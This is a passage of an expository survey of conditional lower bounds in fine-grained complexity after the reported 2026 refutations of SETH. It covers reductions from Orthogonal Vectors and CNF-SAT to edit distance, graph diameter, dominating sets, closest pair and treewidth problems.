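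The final strings will contain N vector gadgets from the first list, and an alignment compares all of them at once. Pairs with larger inner products cost more, and this variation could hide the lower cost of a single orthogonal pair. The reduction therefore makes all non-orthogonal pairs cost the same. One way is to add an extra coordinate that is 0 for every vector in the first list and 1 for every vector in the second. This leaves the inner products unchanged, but the dummy vector (0,…,0,1) now has inner product 1 with every vector in the second list. Each gadget from the first list gets a second part that encodes the dummy vector, padded so that an alignment can use only one of the two parts. Comparing two gadgets then costs a fixed number c if the vectors are orthogonal and c + 1 if they are not.

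The strings must also allow every vector in the first list to be compared with every vector in the second. The first string contains the gadgets of the first list once, and the second string contains the gadgets of the second list twice in a row. The first string can slide along the second into N positions, and each pair of vectors is aligned in one of them. With suitable padding, every position requires the same base number of edits, K, and no other kind of alignment requires fewer edits. If there is no orthogonal pair, the edit distance is K + N(c + 1). If there is one, the position that aligns its two vectors saves at least one edit. With 1,000 vectors in each list and c = 20, the distance is K + 21,000 without an orthogonal pair and at most K + 20,999 with one.

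Since the running time depends on the length of the strings, the reduction has to keep them short. Zhou traces the length through Bringmann and Künnemann's construction and finds that both the length and the time to write the strings down are O(Nd). An edit distance algorithm with exponent 1.9 would therefore solve OV in time O(N^1.9 · d^1.9). As long as the number of clauses is polynomial in n, the factor d^1.9 is only a power of log N and doesn't change the exponent of N. For example, a formula with 100 variables and 10,000 clauses gives lists of about 10^15 vectors of dimension 10,000.

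The bound for edit distance thus needs only the moderate-dimension form of the OV conjecture, which the CNF-SAT hypothesis still implies. A reduction that produced strings of length N·2^√d would not have sufficed, because 2^√d equals N² when d = 4(log N)².

### Circuits instead of formulas

The coordinate gadgets only check whether two bits are both 1, though string comparisons can express far more than that. *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues, 2015) builds gadgets that check much more complicated conditions, and so connects edit distance to a much harder satisfiability problem.

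A branching program is a graph with T layers of W nodes each. Every layer except the last belongs to one of n variables, and each edge from it to the next layer is labeled 0 or 1. The program accepts an assignment if there is a path from a fixed start node to a fixed end node that uses only edges whose labels match the values of their layers' variables. A program with two nodes per layer can test whether an odd number of the n variables are true, using one node for "even so far" and the other for "odd so far". A CNF formula on the same variables needs 2^(n-1) clauses for this test.

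The satisfiability problem asks whether the program accepts any assignment. Abboud and colleagues reduce it to the edit distance, or the LCS, of two binary strings of length

2^(n/2) · T^(O(log W)).

As in the reduction from OV, each string contains a gadget for every assignment to half of the variables. The difference is that the gadgets now have to detect a path. The LCS version builds them recursively:

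1. For nodes u and v in neighbouring layers, the value of one variable decides whether the edge from u to v remains. The gadget for the half that contains this variable is the letter e if the edge remains, and otherwise a letter that never occurs in the other string. The gadget for the other half is always e. The LCS is 1 if the edge remains and 0 if not.
2. A path from u to v in 2^k steps passes through one of the W nodes in the layer halfway between them. For each such node y, the gadget contains smaller gadgets for the paths from u to y and from y to v. Heavy padding ensures that the best alignment compares the parts for the same y in both strings.

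If a path exists, some y gives the full score on both parts; otherwise, every y loses at least one letter. The recursion has log₂ T levels, and each multiplies the length of the gadgets by a power of W, which gives the factor T^(O(log W)). The construction imitates the proof of Savitch's theorem, which gives a classical method for finding paths with little memory.

By Barrington's theorem, a branching program of width 5 and length 4^D can simulate any circuit of depth D whose gates have two inputs. If D grows more slowly than n, 4^D is 2^(o(n)), and the strings have length 2^((1/2+o(1))n). An edit distance algorithm with exponent 1.9 would therefore decide in time 2^((0.95+o(1))n) whether some input makes such a circuit output true. It would do the same for branching programs of size 2^(o(√n)), which can simulate nondeterministic machines that use o(√n) bits of memory. The result extends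 to every problem in Bringmann and Künnemann's framework, including DTW.

One can base the quadratic bound for edit distance on the assumption that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for circuits of depth o(n). This assumption is weaker than the CNF-SAT hypothesis. A CNF formula with polynomially many clauses is a circuit of depth O(log n), so an algorithm that beats exhaustive search on all circuits of depth o(n) also beats it on these formulas. The converse isn't known, so the circuit assumption could hold even if the CNF-SAT hypothesis failed.

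### Why the October algorithms stop short

The Tseitin encoding adds a variable for every gate, so the October algorithms help only with circuits that have few gates. But a circuit of low depth can still have many gates. One of depth 30 can have about a billion, and one of depth o(n) can have 2^(o(n)).

A circuit with 1,000 inputs and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables. Even if the constant in the new running time were 1, the algorithm would take about 2^224,000 steps, while exhaustive search over the inputs would take 2^1000. The algorithm is faster than exhaustive search only if a circuit with n inputs has fewer than about n√log n gates.

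Writing the circuit's output directly as a formula in the inputs would avoid the extra variables, but it can produce clauses too wide for the new algorithms to help. A circuit of depth D depends on at most 2^D inputs, so the clauses have fixed width when D is constant. Once D reaches log₂ n, the output can depend on all n inputs, and a single clause can contain all of them.

Abboud and colleagues argue that even circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can perform most of linear algebra and, it is believed, implement one-way functions and pseudorandom generators, which are designed to hide information. CNF formulas can't even approximately compute the parity of their variables without extra ones. This is a good reason to expect satisfiability to be harder for circuits than for CNF formulas, but it doesn't establish that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for circuits, as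 the quadratic bound requires. Cryptography typically relies on there being no efficient attack, and a 2^(0.95n) algorithm would still be far from efficient. That no algorithm can save even 5% of the exponent is a separate assumption, which was wrong for k-SAT.

### What a faster algorithm would prove

A second argument does not depend on whether the assumption about circuits is true. Earlier work, much of it by Ryan Williams, showed that an algorithm that beats exhaustive search on a class of circuits often leads to a proof that those circuits can't compute some difficult function. Abboud and colleagues apply this to edit distance using E^NP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in time 2^(O(n)) if it has immediate access to answers to NP problems. They show that a truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance or LCS would imply a result nobody had come close to proving, namely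 that E^NP contains problems that no circuits of depth o(n) can solve, even with a separately designed circuit for each input length.

By comparison, the refutation of SETH was known to imply a bound for E^NP only against series-parallel circuits of linear size, a very restricted kind. (Presumably that bound is now a theorem.)

The connection also covers much smaller improvements. Reductions from OV say nothing about logarithmic savings. But a logical formula of polynomial size becomes a branching program of width 5 and polynomial length, so the strings are longer than 2^(n/2) by only a fixed power of n. Since log ℓ is about n/2, an algorithm that saves a large enough power of log ℓ makes up for this extra length and still beats 2^n by a power of n. That is enough to prove a circuit lower bound:

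- If edit distance or LCS can be solved in time O(ℓ²/(log ℓ)^1000), then E^NP contains problems that formulas of size n^5 cannot solve.
- If they can be solved in time O(ℓ²/(log ℓ)^c) for every c, then some problem that a nondeterministic machine solves in time 2^(O(n)) has no circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth.

The best exact algorithm that Abboud and colleagues knew of saves a factor of (log ℓ)², which leaves a large gap between the exponents 2 and 1000. They attributed part of the gap to inefficient gadgets and expected others to narrow it.

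*Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Mao and Rubinstein, 2026) gives algorithms that save more than any power of log ℓ, but they only approximate the answer. A deterministic algorithm that computed the exact distance in the same time would imply the second bound in the list. For DTW, Wang shows that even a deterministic constant-factor approximation algorithm running in truly subquadratic time would imply that E^NP has no circuits of polynomial size and depth o(n).

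These theorems show that a faster algorithm would be hard to find, not that none exists. Most theorists believe the circuit lower bounds that such an algorithm would imply, so deriving them would not produce a contradiction. It has also been somewhat less convincing since October to argue that a result is out of reach because it would settle an old open problem.

### A hypothesis built on self-reference

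Another possible replacement for SETH is the self-referential hypothesis that Zhou used in November 2026. It comes from *Self-Referential K-SAT and the Finite Analogue of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The construction starts with random formulas of width (1 + ε)·log₂ n, rounded up, and about n^(2+ε) clauses. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a formula has about 1.4 million clauses of 11 literals each. Each clause excludes one assignment in 2,048, and the construction uses enough clauses that, on average, one of the 2^1000 assignments satisfies the formula. Fang and colleagues prove that the number of satisfying assignments approaches a Poisson distribution as n grows. With an average of one, about 37% of the formulas have no satisfying assignment and another 37% have exactly one.

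Now take a formula with exactly one solution and find a redundant clause, one whose removal adds no solutions. Replace it with a clause on the same variables that the solution violates. The new formula has no solution at all. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, give a tiny example with two variables:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ y).

The only solution is x = y = 1, and the last clause is redundant because it repeats the first. Changing the last clause to (¬x ∨ ¬y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. Someone who has seen only the first three clauses can't tell which formula it is. The formula refers to itself in the sense that its solution determines the clause that makes it unsatisfiable. The papers compare this with Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability.

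The self-referential hypothesis states that no deterministic algorithm decides satisfiability for all the formulas in this family, with and without the replaced clause, in time 2^((1-δ)n) up to a polynomial factor, for any δ > 0. Zhou turns these formulas into OV instances with Williams's reduction, and the existing string reductions do the rest. Under the hypothesis, no deterministic algorithm computes any of the following exactly in truly subquadratic time:

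- the edit distance or LCS of two binary strings;
- the DTW distance of two sequences with values in {0, 1, 2, 4, 8}, where matching a with b costs |a − b|;
- the DTW distance of two strings over five symbols, where every mismatch costs 1.

The proof is sound, but the self-referential hypothesis is a stronger assumption than the bounds require. An algorithm that refuted the CNF-SAT hypothesis would also work on this family of formulas. So the self-referential hypothesis implies the CNF-SAT hypothesis, at least for deterministic algorithms, and the CNF-SAT hypothesis already implies the bounds Zhou derives. The self-referential hypothesis could add a reason to believe that these formulas are hard.

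The main reason Fang and colleagues give is a theorem about partial information. For every constant c < 1 and every selection of n^c clauses from a suitable formula with one solution, there is an unsatisfiable formula that agrees with the original on those clauses. Algorithms that read so few clauses therefore can't decide satisfiability. But an ordinary algorithm reads the whole formula, which takes only polynomial time, and the theorem doesn't limit how quickly it can finish after that. Fang and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem is not a bound on running time.

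A simple example shows how weak this kind of evidence is. The equations x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and so on up to xₙ = x₁ have a solution, but they have none if the last one is changed to xₙ ≠ x₁. If any one constraint is left out, the rest are compatible with both outcomes. Partial information is therefore useless here too, yet going through the constraints once in order solves the whole system in linear time.

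Fang and colleagues also prove that these formulas require exponentially long refutations in Resolution and several other proof systems. This is more substantial, but the bounds are only 2^(cn) for some small constant c > 0, whereas the hypothesis requires a bound of nearly 2^n. They also apply only to algorithms whose reasoning can be expressed in those systems. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves large random systems of linear equations modulo 2 in polynomial time, even though these also require exponentially long Resolution proofs.

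The remaining evidence for the quadratic bound is that no known algorithm saves a fixed fraction of the exponent at width log n. OpenAI's algorithm needs each variable to occur fewer times than some fixed power of log n after sparsification. Fang and colleagues calculate that at this width, the guaranteed limit on occurrences is larger than any fixed power of n. The existing proof therefore doesn't carry over, but a better sparsification method might change this.

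The hypothesis has had little testing, and no independent group seems to have tried to refute it so far. The version that Zhou cites is dated 29 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Luo and Xu, who made a further case for it in November, were both among those who proposed it, and Zhou has written several earlier papers on self-reference with Xu. One of these, *SAT requires exhaustive search* (2025), prompted a comment from Allender and Williams, and Xu and Zhou published a reply. *Solution-Space Geometry of Logarithmic-Width K-SAT and Self-Referential Hardness* (2026) studies the same kind of formulas but takes the Poisson theorem from Fang and colleagues.

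### String algorithms since October

No exact truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance, LCS or DTW seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On 2 October, however, Egor Gorbachev posted an approximation algorithm that runs in about ℓ^(11/6) time and finds a sequence of edits at most three times as long as necessary, slightly better than the previous factor of 3 + ε. Four days later OpenAI posted a randomized algorithm that comes within a factor of 1 + ε in time ℓ^(1+o(1)). Gorbachev (2026), in *Edit Distance Approximation*, acknowledges that OpenAI's algorithm supersedes the earlier result, though only when every edit has the same weight.

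An almost linear approximation is compatible with the quadratic bound. In the reduction from OV, an orthogonal pair may change a distance of K + 21,000 by a single edit, and an answer accurate to within 1% can't reveal that difference. Wang notes that for ordinary edit distance, no known lower bound ruled out a truly subquadratic approximation within a factor of 1 + ε, so OpenAI's algorithm did not refute one.

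If different edits may have different weights, some quadratic bounds need no hypothesis. Gorbachev considers alphabets with about ℓ symbols and an arbitrary table of weights for replacing one symbol with another. Any single entry among about ℓ² can determine whether the strings are close or far apart, so every algorithm must read on the order of ℓ² entries, however rough an approximation it is allowed. This argument fails for alphabets of constant size, where Gorbachev uses OV instead.

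Most of the recent papers on strings have been easy to adjust because many authors already cited the OV conjecture instead of SETH. For example, *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (September 2026) shows that if OV is hard, deciding whether two strings of length ℓ have DTW distance at most k takes nearly ℓ·k time. The same problem is easier for edit distance, where an algorithm by Landau and Vishkin takes O(ℓ + k²) time. For strings of a million letters and k = 1,000, these bounds are about a billion steps for DTW and two million for edit distance.

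After the refutations, Gorbachev writes that the OV hypothesis "still stands" and uses the already refuted APSP hypothesis only as an informal sign that large improvements are out of reach. *Bounded Weighted Edit Distance with Metric Costs* (Wang, 2026) also cites OV for the quadratic bound. Wang's other paper, from October, still attributes the exact bound for DTW to SETH, although its own new results rest on other assumptions. *Location-Aware Matching Statistics* (Ayad, Loukides and Pissis, 2026), a November paper on a faster substitute for edit distance, states only that "conditional lower bounds suggest" there is no truly subquadratic algorithm, without naming a hypothesis. It cites four works for this, including the branching-program paper, so the statement would remain defensible even if the OV conjecture failed.

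## What happens to the bounds for graph diameter, dominating sets and nearest neighbours?

The reduction from Orthogonal Vectors (OV) to edit distance works even when the vectors are long, so the bound for edit distance can be based on the CNF-SAT hypothesis. The same is true of some other well-known consequences of SETH, but not all. It depends on how much the answer changes when two vectors both have a 1 in a single coordinate. In graph problems, one such coordinate can change the answer completely, however long the vectors are. In many problems about distances between points, its effect shrinks as the vectors get longer, so the bounds depend on the low-dimension form of the OV conjecture.

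### Telling diameter 2 from diameter 3

A breadth-first search from every vertex finds the diameter of a sparse graph with n vertices in about n² steps. *Approximating the diameter of a graph* (Roditty and Vassilevska Williams, 2012) gives a faster algorithm that estimates it. On a graph with m edges and diameter D, it takes about m√n steps and returns a number between ⌊2D/3⌋ and D. For a sparse graph with a million vertices, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion. But the algorithm can return 2 both when D = 2 and when D = 3, and the paper shows that telling these two cases apart in truly subquadratic time would refute SETH.

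The reduction is easiest to describe starting from OV. Given two lists of N vectors of dimension d, create a vertex for every vector, a vertex for every coordinate and two hubs, u and v. Then add these edges:

- from each vector to the coordinates where it has a 1;
- from u to every vector in the first list and every coordinate;
- from v to every vector in the second list and every coordinate;
- from u to v.

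If two vectors from different lists both have a 1 in the same coordinate, they are at distance 2, because both are adjacent to that coordinate. If they are orthogonal, they have no common neighbour, and the shortest path between them runs through both hubs and has length 3. The hubs keep all other pairs of vertices within distance 2. The diameter is therefore 3 if there is an orthogonal pair and 2 otherwise.

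The four-variable formula used earlier to illustrate Williams's reduction gives a first list of (1,0,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,1), (0,1,0) and a second list of (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,1), (0,0,1). The graph has 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 vertices. Each of the twelve 1s in the vectors gives an edge, and the hubs add 15 more, for a total of 27. The vector (1,0,1) is at distance 2 from every vector in the second list, while (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are at distance 3. Five pairs are at distance 3, one for each satisfying assignment.

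In general, the graph has 2N + d + 2 vertices and at most 2Nd + 2N + 2d + 1 edges. A diameter algorithm that takes M^(2-ε) steps on M edges would therefore solve OV in time N^(2-ε) times a polynomial in d, which contradicts the moderate-dimension form of the OV conjecture. (To make the graph sparse in the strict sense, one can add about Nd more vertices and join each to both hubs, which doesn't change the diameter.) When the coordinates come from the clauses of a formula, a clause vertex may have any number of neighbours, so clause width doesn't matter and the CNF-SAT hypothesis supports the full bound.

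It also supports the bound on approximation, since any estimate within a factor smaller than 3/2 distinguishes diameter 2 from diameter 3. Backurs, Roditty and colleagues mention a later algorithm that achieves the factor 3/2 in about m^1.5 time. So if the OV conjecture holds, a 3/2 approximation on sparse graphs takes at most about m^1.5 time, while any better approximation takes nearly m². The new algorithm for shortest paths between all pairs doesn't help, because it takes n^2.9995 steps, far more than the n² that repeated breadth-first search takes on sparse graphs.

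### Dominating sets

An algorithm can look for a k-dominating set (k vertices that between them are adjacent to all the others) by checking every set of k vertices against every other vertex. This takes about n^(k+1) steps, and fast matrix multiplication reduces it to n^(k+o(1)) for k ≥ 7, which matches the lower bound of nearly n^k that Pătraşcu and Williams derived from SETH. Fischer, Künnemann and Redžić later observed that the bound also follows from the k-OV conjecture, where the task is to choose one vector from each of k lists so that every coordinate has a 0 in at least one of them. Chukhin points out that this keeps the bound alive after the refutation of SETH, and gives a construction:

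1. Create a vertex for each of the kN vectors and join all of these vertices to each other.
2. For every coordinate, create k + 1 identical vertices and join each of them to the vectors that have a 0 in that coordinate.
3. For every list, create k + 1 identical vertices and join each of them to all the vectors in that list.

The vertices from steps 2 and 3 are not adjacent to one another. A dominating set of k vertices can't contain all k + 1 copies for a given list, so it must include a vector from that list to dominate a missing copy. Since there are k lists, the set consists of exactly one vector from each. It dominates the copies for a coordinate only if one of these vectors has a 0 there. The graph therefore has a dominating set of size k exactly when the k-OV instance has a solution.

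For k = 3 and three lists of 1,000 vectors of dimension 50, the graph has 3,000 + 4 × 53 = 3,212 vertices. In general, k lists of N vectors of dimension d give a graph with kN + (k+1)(d+k) vertices. For fixed k, this is proportional to N even when d is as large as N. Since the reduction works for such long vectors, the bound for dominating sets follows from an assumption even weaker than the moderate-dimension form of the k-OV conjecture.

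The OV conjecture for two lists is not enough, though, because it is not known to imply the conjecture for k lists. The CNF-SAT hypothesis does imply the k-list conjecture, so it supports the bound for every k.

### An OV algorithm would speed up a whole class of properties

Both graph problems concern first-order properties, which are those that can be stated with "for all" and "there is" ranging over single elements. A graph has diameter at most 2 if for all vertices x and y there is a vertex z that equals or neighbours each of them. It has a k-dominating set if there are vertices x1, …, xk such that every vertex y equals or neighbours at least one of them. The diameter property uses three of these quantifiers and the dominating set property uses k + 1. Many queries to relational databases are also first-order.

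For a structure with m entries, such as the edges of a graph or the rows of a database, a straightforward algorithm checks a first-order property with k + 1 quantifiers in O(m^k) time. Gao, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved in *Completeness for First-Order Properties on Sparse Structures with Algorithmic Applications* that OV is complete for the class of these properties. If OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm in moderate dimension, then for every k ≥ 2 one can check all such properties in O(m^(k-ε)) time for some ε > 0.

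The difficulty in proving this is that a first-order property can refer to edges that are absent. Suppose the property asks whether some set S in a collection is contained in some set T, and all the sets together have m elements. S is contained in T exactly when S is disjoint from the complement of T. This is an OV question, but the complements may have about m² elements in total, so even writing them down takes too long. A randomized way around this works as follows, for a small constant δ > 0:

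1. At most m^(1-δ) of the sets T have more than m^δ elements. Compare these directly with every S, which takes about m^(2-δ) steps.
2. For the other sets T, use a random hash function that maps each element to one of m^(2δ) values. If S has an element outside T, the hash value of that element coincides with one from T with probability at most m^(-δ).
3. Repeat this with about 3/δ independent hash functions. The probability that all of them miss the difference is at most m^(-3), which is small enough to cover all m² pairs of sets.

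The complement of T is now taken over only m^(2δ) hash values per function, so the result is an OV instance of dimension about (3/δ)·m^(2δ). The theorem is about moderate dimension because this is a small power of m. The published proof is deterministic and also covers the other kinds of first-order properties.

The theorem and the reduction from OV to diameter together show that distinguishing diameter 2 from diameter 3 on sparse graphs is equivalent to OV in moderate dimension. No such equivalence is known for edit distance. A refutation of the conjecture would be immediately useful for these graph problems, and every failed attempt to improve the diameter test is evidence that OV is hard.

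Fischer lists bounds for checking certain first-order properties among those that lost their basis when the Hyperclique hypothesis was refuted. The completeness theorem doesn't use that hypothesis. Some lower bounds in database theory rely on a weaker assumption about hypercliques, which Fischer's algorithm doesn't refute. The assumption only rules out algorithms whose running time is nearly linear in the number of hyperedges.

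### Nearest neighbours and small gaps

In nearest neighbour search, an algorithm may preprocess N points and must then find the one closest to each query. Lower bounds usually come from a simpler problem, bichromatic closest pair, which asks for the closest pair of points with one from each of two lists. A fast data structure for nearest neighbour search would also solve this problem quickly. For example, if it preprocesses N points in time N^3 and answers a query in time N^(1-ε), we can divide the first list into N^(5/6) buckets of N^(1/6) points each. Preprocessing all the buckets takes N^(5/6) · N^(1/2) = N^(4/3) steps, and querying every bucket with every point of the second list takes N^(2-ε/6). The same argument works for any polynomial preprocessing time if the buckets are small enough.

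Finding the exact closest pair is hard in any dimension in which OV is hard. *On Closest Pair in Euclidean Metric* (2018) gives an alternative to an older proof of this. It replaces each bit of a d-bit vector with five bits, chosen so that two corresponding blocks differ in four places if both original bits are 1 and in two places otherwise. Two points are then at Hamming distance 2d if the original vectors are orthogonal and at least 2d + 2 if they are not. For d = 1,000, an algorithm with an error of 1% can't distinguish 2,000 from 2,002.

 

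Some bounds need only such a small gap. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) considers the largest distance between points in a set that changes over time. If OV is hard, no algorithm that works for every accuracy ε can handle each change in time n^(1-γ), even with an extra factor polynomial in the dimension d and 1/ε. The paper assumes the low-dimension form of the OV conjecture, but the moderate-dimension form would apparently suffice, since the bound already allows a polynomial factor in d.

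A large gap is also easy to get if the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate, known as the L-infinity distance. It is enough to replace each bit by a number:

| | second list, bit 0: 2 | second list, bit 1: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| first list, bit 0: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first list, bit 1: 3 | 1 | **3** |

The distance is 1 for orthogonal vectors and 3 for all others, in every dimension. The CNF-SAT hypothesis therefore rules out truly subquadratic approximation within any factor below 3. *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search under L-infinity* (2020) obtains this factor from a closely related problem about subsets, and shows that no natural reduction from OV can do better. The table suggests a reason for this limit, since one can go from 3 to 0 through 2 and 1 in three steps, each corresponding to an allowed combination of bits. By the triangle inequality,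 the values in the forbidden combination are then at most three times as far apart as the farthest allowed pair.

### Proofs in two halves

Euclidean, Manhattan and Hamming distance and the inner product all add up contributions from every coordinate. For these, a gap that doesn't shrink with the dimension is much harder to obtain. The natural tool is a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which is written so redundantly that a verifier can detect errors by reading a few random bits. But the redundancy makes the proof too long to use here. Even if the proof that an assignment satisfies a formula has only 10n bits, splitting it in half gives lists of 2^(5n) vectors, far more than the 2^n assignments.

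In *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P*, Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017) avoid this by splitting the assignment before encoding it. Alice knows the values of half the variables, Bob knows the rest, and each writes a proof about their own half. Each side still has only N = 2^(n/2) half-assignments, and the redundancy only makes the vectors longer. In this simple form the plan is impossible, because Alice and Bob would have to determine whether two sets are disjoint while exchanging very little information. They therefore get help from Merlin, who knows the whole assignment but may lie.

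Let d be the number of clauses. Alice and Bob each have a vector that marks the clauses their half leaves unsatisfied, and they want to know whether the vectors are orthogonal. They cut both vectors into T rows of d/T bits and turn each row into a polynomial that takes those bits as its values at x = 1, 2, …, d/T. Then they multiply the polynomials for corresponding rows and add the products. The sum is 0 at all d/T points exactly when the vectors are orthogonal.

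For example, if d = 4, T = 2 and Alice's rows are (1,0) and (0,1), her polynomials are 2 − x and x − 1. If Bob's rows are (0,1) and (0,0), the sum is (2 − x)(x − 1), which is 0 at both points. If Bob's rows are (1,0) and (0,0), the sum is (2 − x)², which is 1 at x = 1.

Merlin sends Alice a polynomial that he claims is the sum. She checks that it is 0 at the d/T points. Then she and Bob pick a random x, and Bob sends her the values of his polynomials at x. Alice uses them to compute the sum at x and compares it with the value of Merlin's polynomial there. If the vectors are not orthogonal, Merlin has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check at the d/T points. In the example, where all calculations are modulo 17, two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 17 possible values of x, so Alice detects the wrong polynomial with probability at least 15/17. In general, the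 probability is at least 1/2.

We can turn this into an inner product by creating a vector for each pairing of a half-assignment for Alice with a message from Merlin. Each coordinate corresponds to a choice of x and a message from Bob. Alice's vector has a 1 wherever she would accept, and Bob's has a 1 wherever the message is the one he would send. Their inner product counts the values of x for which Alice accepts. It reaches the maximum for some pair of vectors if the formula is satisfiable, and is at most half of that for every pair otherwise.

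Repeating the random check widens the gap. Abboud and colleagues showed that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm approximates the largest inner product between two lists of vectors to within a factor of 2^((log N)^(1-o(1))). Earlier bounds had ruled out only factors approaching 1.

### Where the number of clauses matters

Merlin's message has about (d log d)/T bits and Bob's has about T log d. The number of vectors grows by a factor exponential in the length of Merlin's message, and their dimension is exponential in the length of Bob's, so both messages must be much shorter than n bits. Abboud and colleagues use sparsification to assume that d is proportional to n, so setting T to about (log n)² makes both messages short enough.

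The protocol can handle more clauses than that. With d = n^1.5 and T = √n·(log n)², Merlin sends about n/log n bits and Bob about √n·(log n)³, both much less than n. The same works for d = n^a for any a < 2, although fewer repetitions are possible and the resulting factor is smaller. The method fails at n² clauses, because the product of the two message lengths is then larger than n². A cleverer protocol of this type wouldn't help, since the total length of the messages is known to be at least about √d.

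The CNF-SAT hypothesis can therefore still support a bound for approximate maximum inner product, but only if formulas with n^(2-δ) clauses are hard for some δ > 0, which the hypothesis doesn't guarantee. This follows from the message lengths, though nobody seems to have published it. Zhou's self-referential formulas have slightly more than n² clauses, so they don't meet this condition.

Several other results start from the same vectors and need the same assumption. One is that, given two collections of strings, it is hard to find a pair whose common subsequence is even roughly as long as the longest for any pair. Another is that, given a regular expression and N strings, it is hard to find a string that comes anywhere close to matching, even if one of them matches exactly.

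Reducing OV to approximating the smallest inner product requires no such machinery, because even an algorithm that is correct within a factor of 100 must return 0 when the minimum is 0. Chen and Williams (2018) proved in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* that this problem is equivalent to OV in both moderate and low dimension.

### Why closest pair needs short vectors

*Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Rubinstein, 2018) showed under SETH that, for Euclidean, Manhattan and Hamming distance, for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that approximating the closest pair within a factor of 1 + ε takes at least about N^(2-δ) time. The requirements are stricter here because, if Bob has K possible messages, the protocol changes the distance by a fraction of only about 1/K. For a fixed ε, K must therefore be constant, and so must T.

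This is impossible with polynomials, because sending even one value takes about log d bits. Rubinstein replaces them with algebraic-geometry codes, which allow the same check with numbers whose size depends only on T. Bob then sends about T log T bits and Merlin about (d log T)/T.

If d = c log N, Merlin's messages multiply the number of vectors by N raised to a constant times (c log T)/T, and a large enough constant T makes this exponent as small as needed. If d = (log N)^1.5, the factor exceeds every fixed power of N as N grows, for any constant T. The proof therefore needs the low-dimension form of the OV conjecture, which no open hypothesis about satisfiability is known to imply.

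A better proof wouldn't remove this dependence, because Chen and Williams showed that the implication also holds in the other direction. If OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm in low dimension, then there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for every ε > 0, the closest pair can be approximated within 1 + ε in time O(N^(2-δ)). They reduce closest pair to approximate maximum inner product using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give nearby points the same hash value, and then reduce that problem to OV. The second step turns vectors of dimension c log N into vectors whose dimension is log N times an exponential function of c, so the reduction works for constant c but is useless in moderate dimension.

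The bound for closest pair thus holds if and only if the low-dimension form does, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis could support the bound only by implying that form. The long search for better nearest neighbour algorithms is therefore now direct evidence for the low-dimension form. The best algorithm for closest pair that Rubinstein mentions, by Alman, Chan and Williams, takes about N^(2-ε^(1/3)) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so its saving over quadratic time disappears as ε approaches 0.

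The two forms of the conjecture also differ in which problems their refutation would speed up. An OV algorithm with running time N^1.9 · 2^(√d) would be enough to approximate the closest pair in truly subquadratic time, but it would not speed up graph diameter, where the vectors may be much longer. An algorithm with running time N^1.9 times a polynomial in d would speed up both.

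## What remains of the bounds for treewidth, Set Cover and Subset Sum?

For many hard graph problems, the best algorithms take time exponential in the graph's treewidth. SETH used to determine the exact base of that exponential. The October algorithms don't improve these running times, and the CNF-SAT hypothesis implies the same bases.

A path decomposition of a graph is a sequence of sets of vertices, called bags. The two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must be consecutive. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the pathwidth of a graph is the smallest width of any path decomposition. In a tree decomposition, the bags form a tree instead of a sequence, and the bags that contain a given vertex must be connected. The treewidth is the smallest width of any tree decomposition, and it is never larger than the pathwidth.

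A ladder, for example, has two rails a1, a2, a3, … and b1, b2, b3, … and a rung between each ai and bi. The bags {a1, b1, a2}, {b1, a2, b2}, {a2, b2, a3} and so on show that a ladder of any length has pathwidth at most 2. Treewidth and pathwidth can differ. A complete binary tree with 2^20 leaves has treewidth 1 and pathwidth 10.

An algorithm can find the largest independent set in a ladder by going through the bags in order. For each of the eight subsets of the current bag, it stores the size of the largest independent set among the vertices seen so far that contains exactly those vertices of the bag. It can discard vertices that have left the bag, because they have no edges to later vertices. A ladder with 1,000 rungs has 2^2000 sets of vertices, but the algorithm computes only about 16,000 table entries.

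On a graph of pathwidth pw, this method takes time 2^pw times a polynomial. Dominating Set takes 3^pw, because each vertex in the bag has three states: chosen, already adjacent to a chosen vertex, or not yet dominated. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh proved that, under SETH, no algorithm lowers the base 2 or the base 3 by any fixed amount. They proved the same for the base q in colouring a graph with q colours. Because treewidth is at most pathwidth, their bounds apply to treewidth too.

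### From a formula to a long, thin graph

The reduction for Independent Set turns a formula with n variables into a graph whose pathwidth is only slightly larger than n. A simplified version for k-SAT works as follows:

1. Write the list of m clauses n + 1 times in a row. This gives M = m(n+1) columns, one for each copy of a clause.
2. For every variable, create a path with two vertices in each column, a left one and a right one. Choosing the left vertex means "true" and choosing the right one means "false".
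3. In each column, add a clique with one vertex for each literal of the clause. Join each of these vertices to the path vertex that would make its literal false.

The task is to find an independent set of nM + M vertices. Such a set must contain one vertex from every pair and one from every clique. The vertex from each clique identifies a literal that is true in that clique's column.

A variable can change its value at most once along its path, from true to false, because each right vertex is adjacent to the next left one. There are therefore at most n changes, so at least one of the n + 1 copies of the formula contains none. The values in that copy satisfy every clause.

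A path decomposition can sweep through the columns from left to right. Each bag needs only one vertex from each of the n paths, the clique of the current column and one more vertex, so the width is at most n + k. For 100 variables and 1,000 clauses of width 3, the graph has about 20.5 million vertices, but its pathwidth is at most 103.

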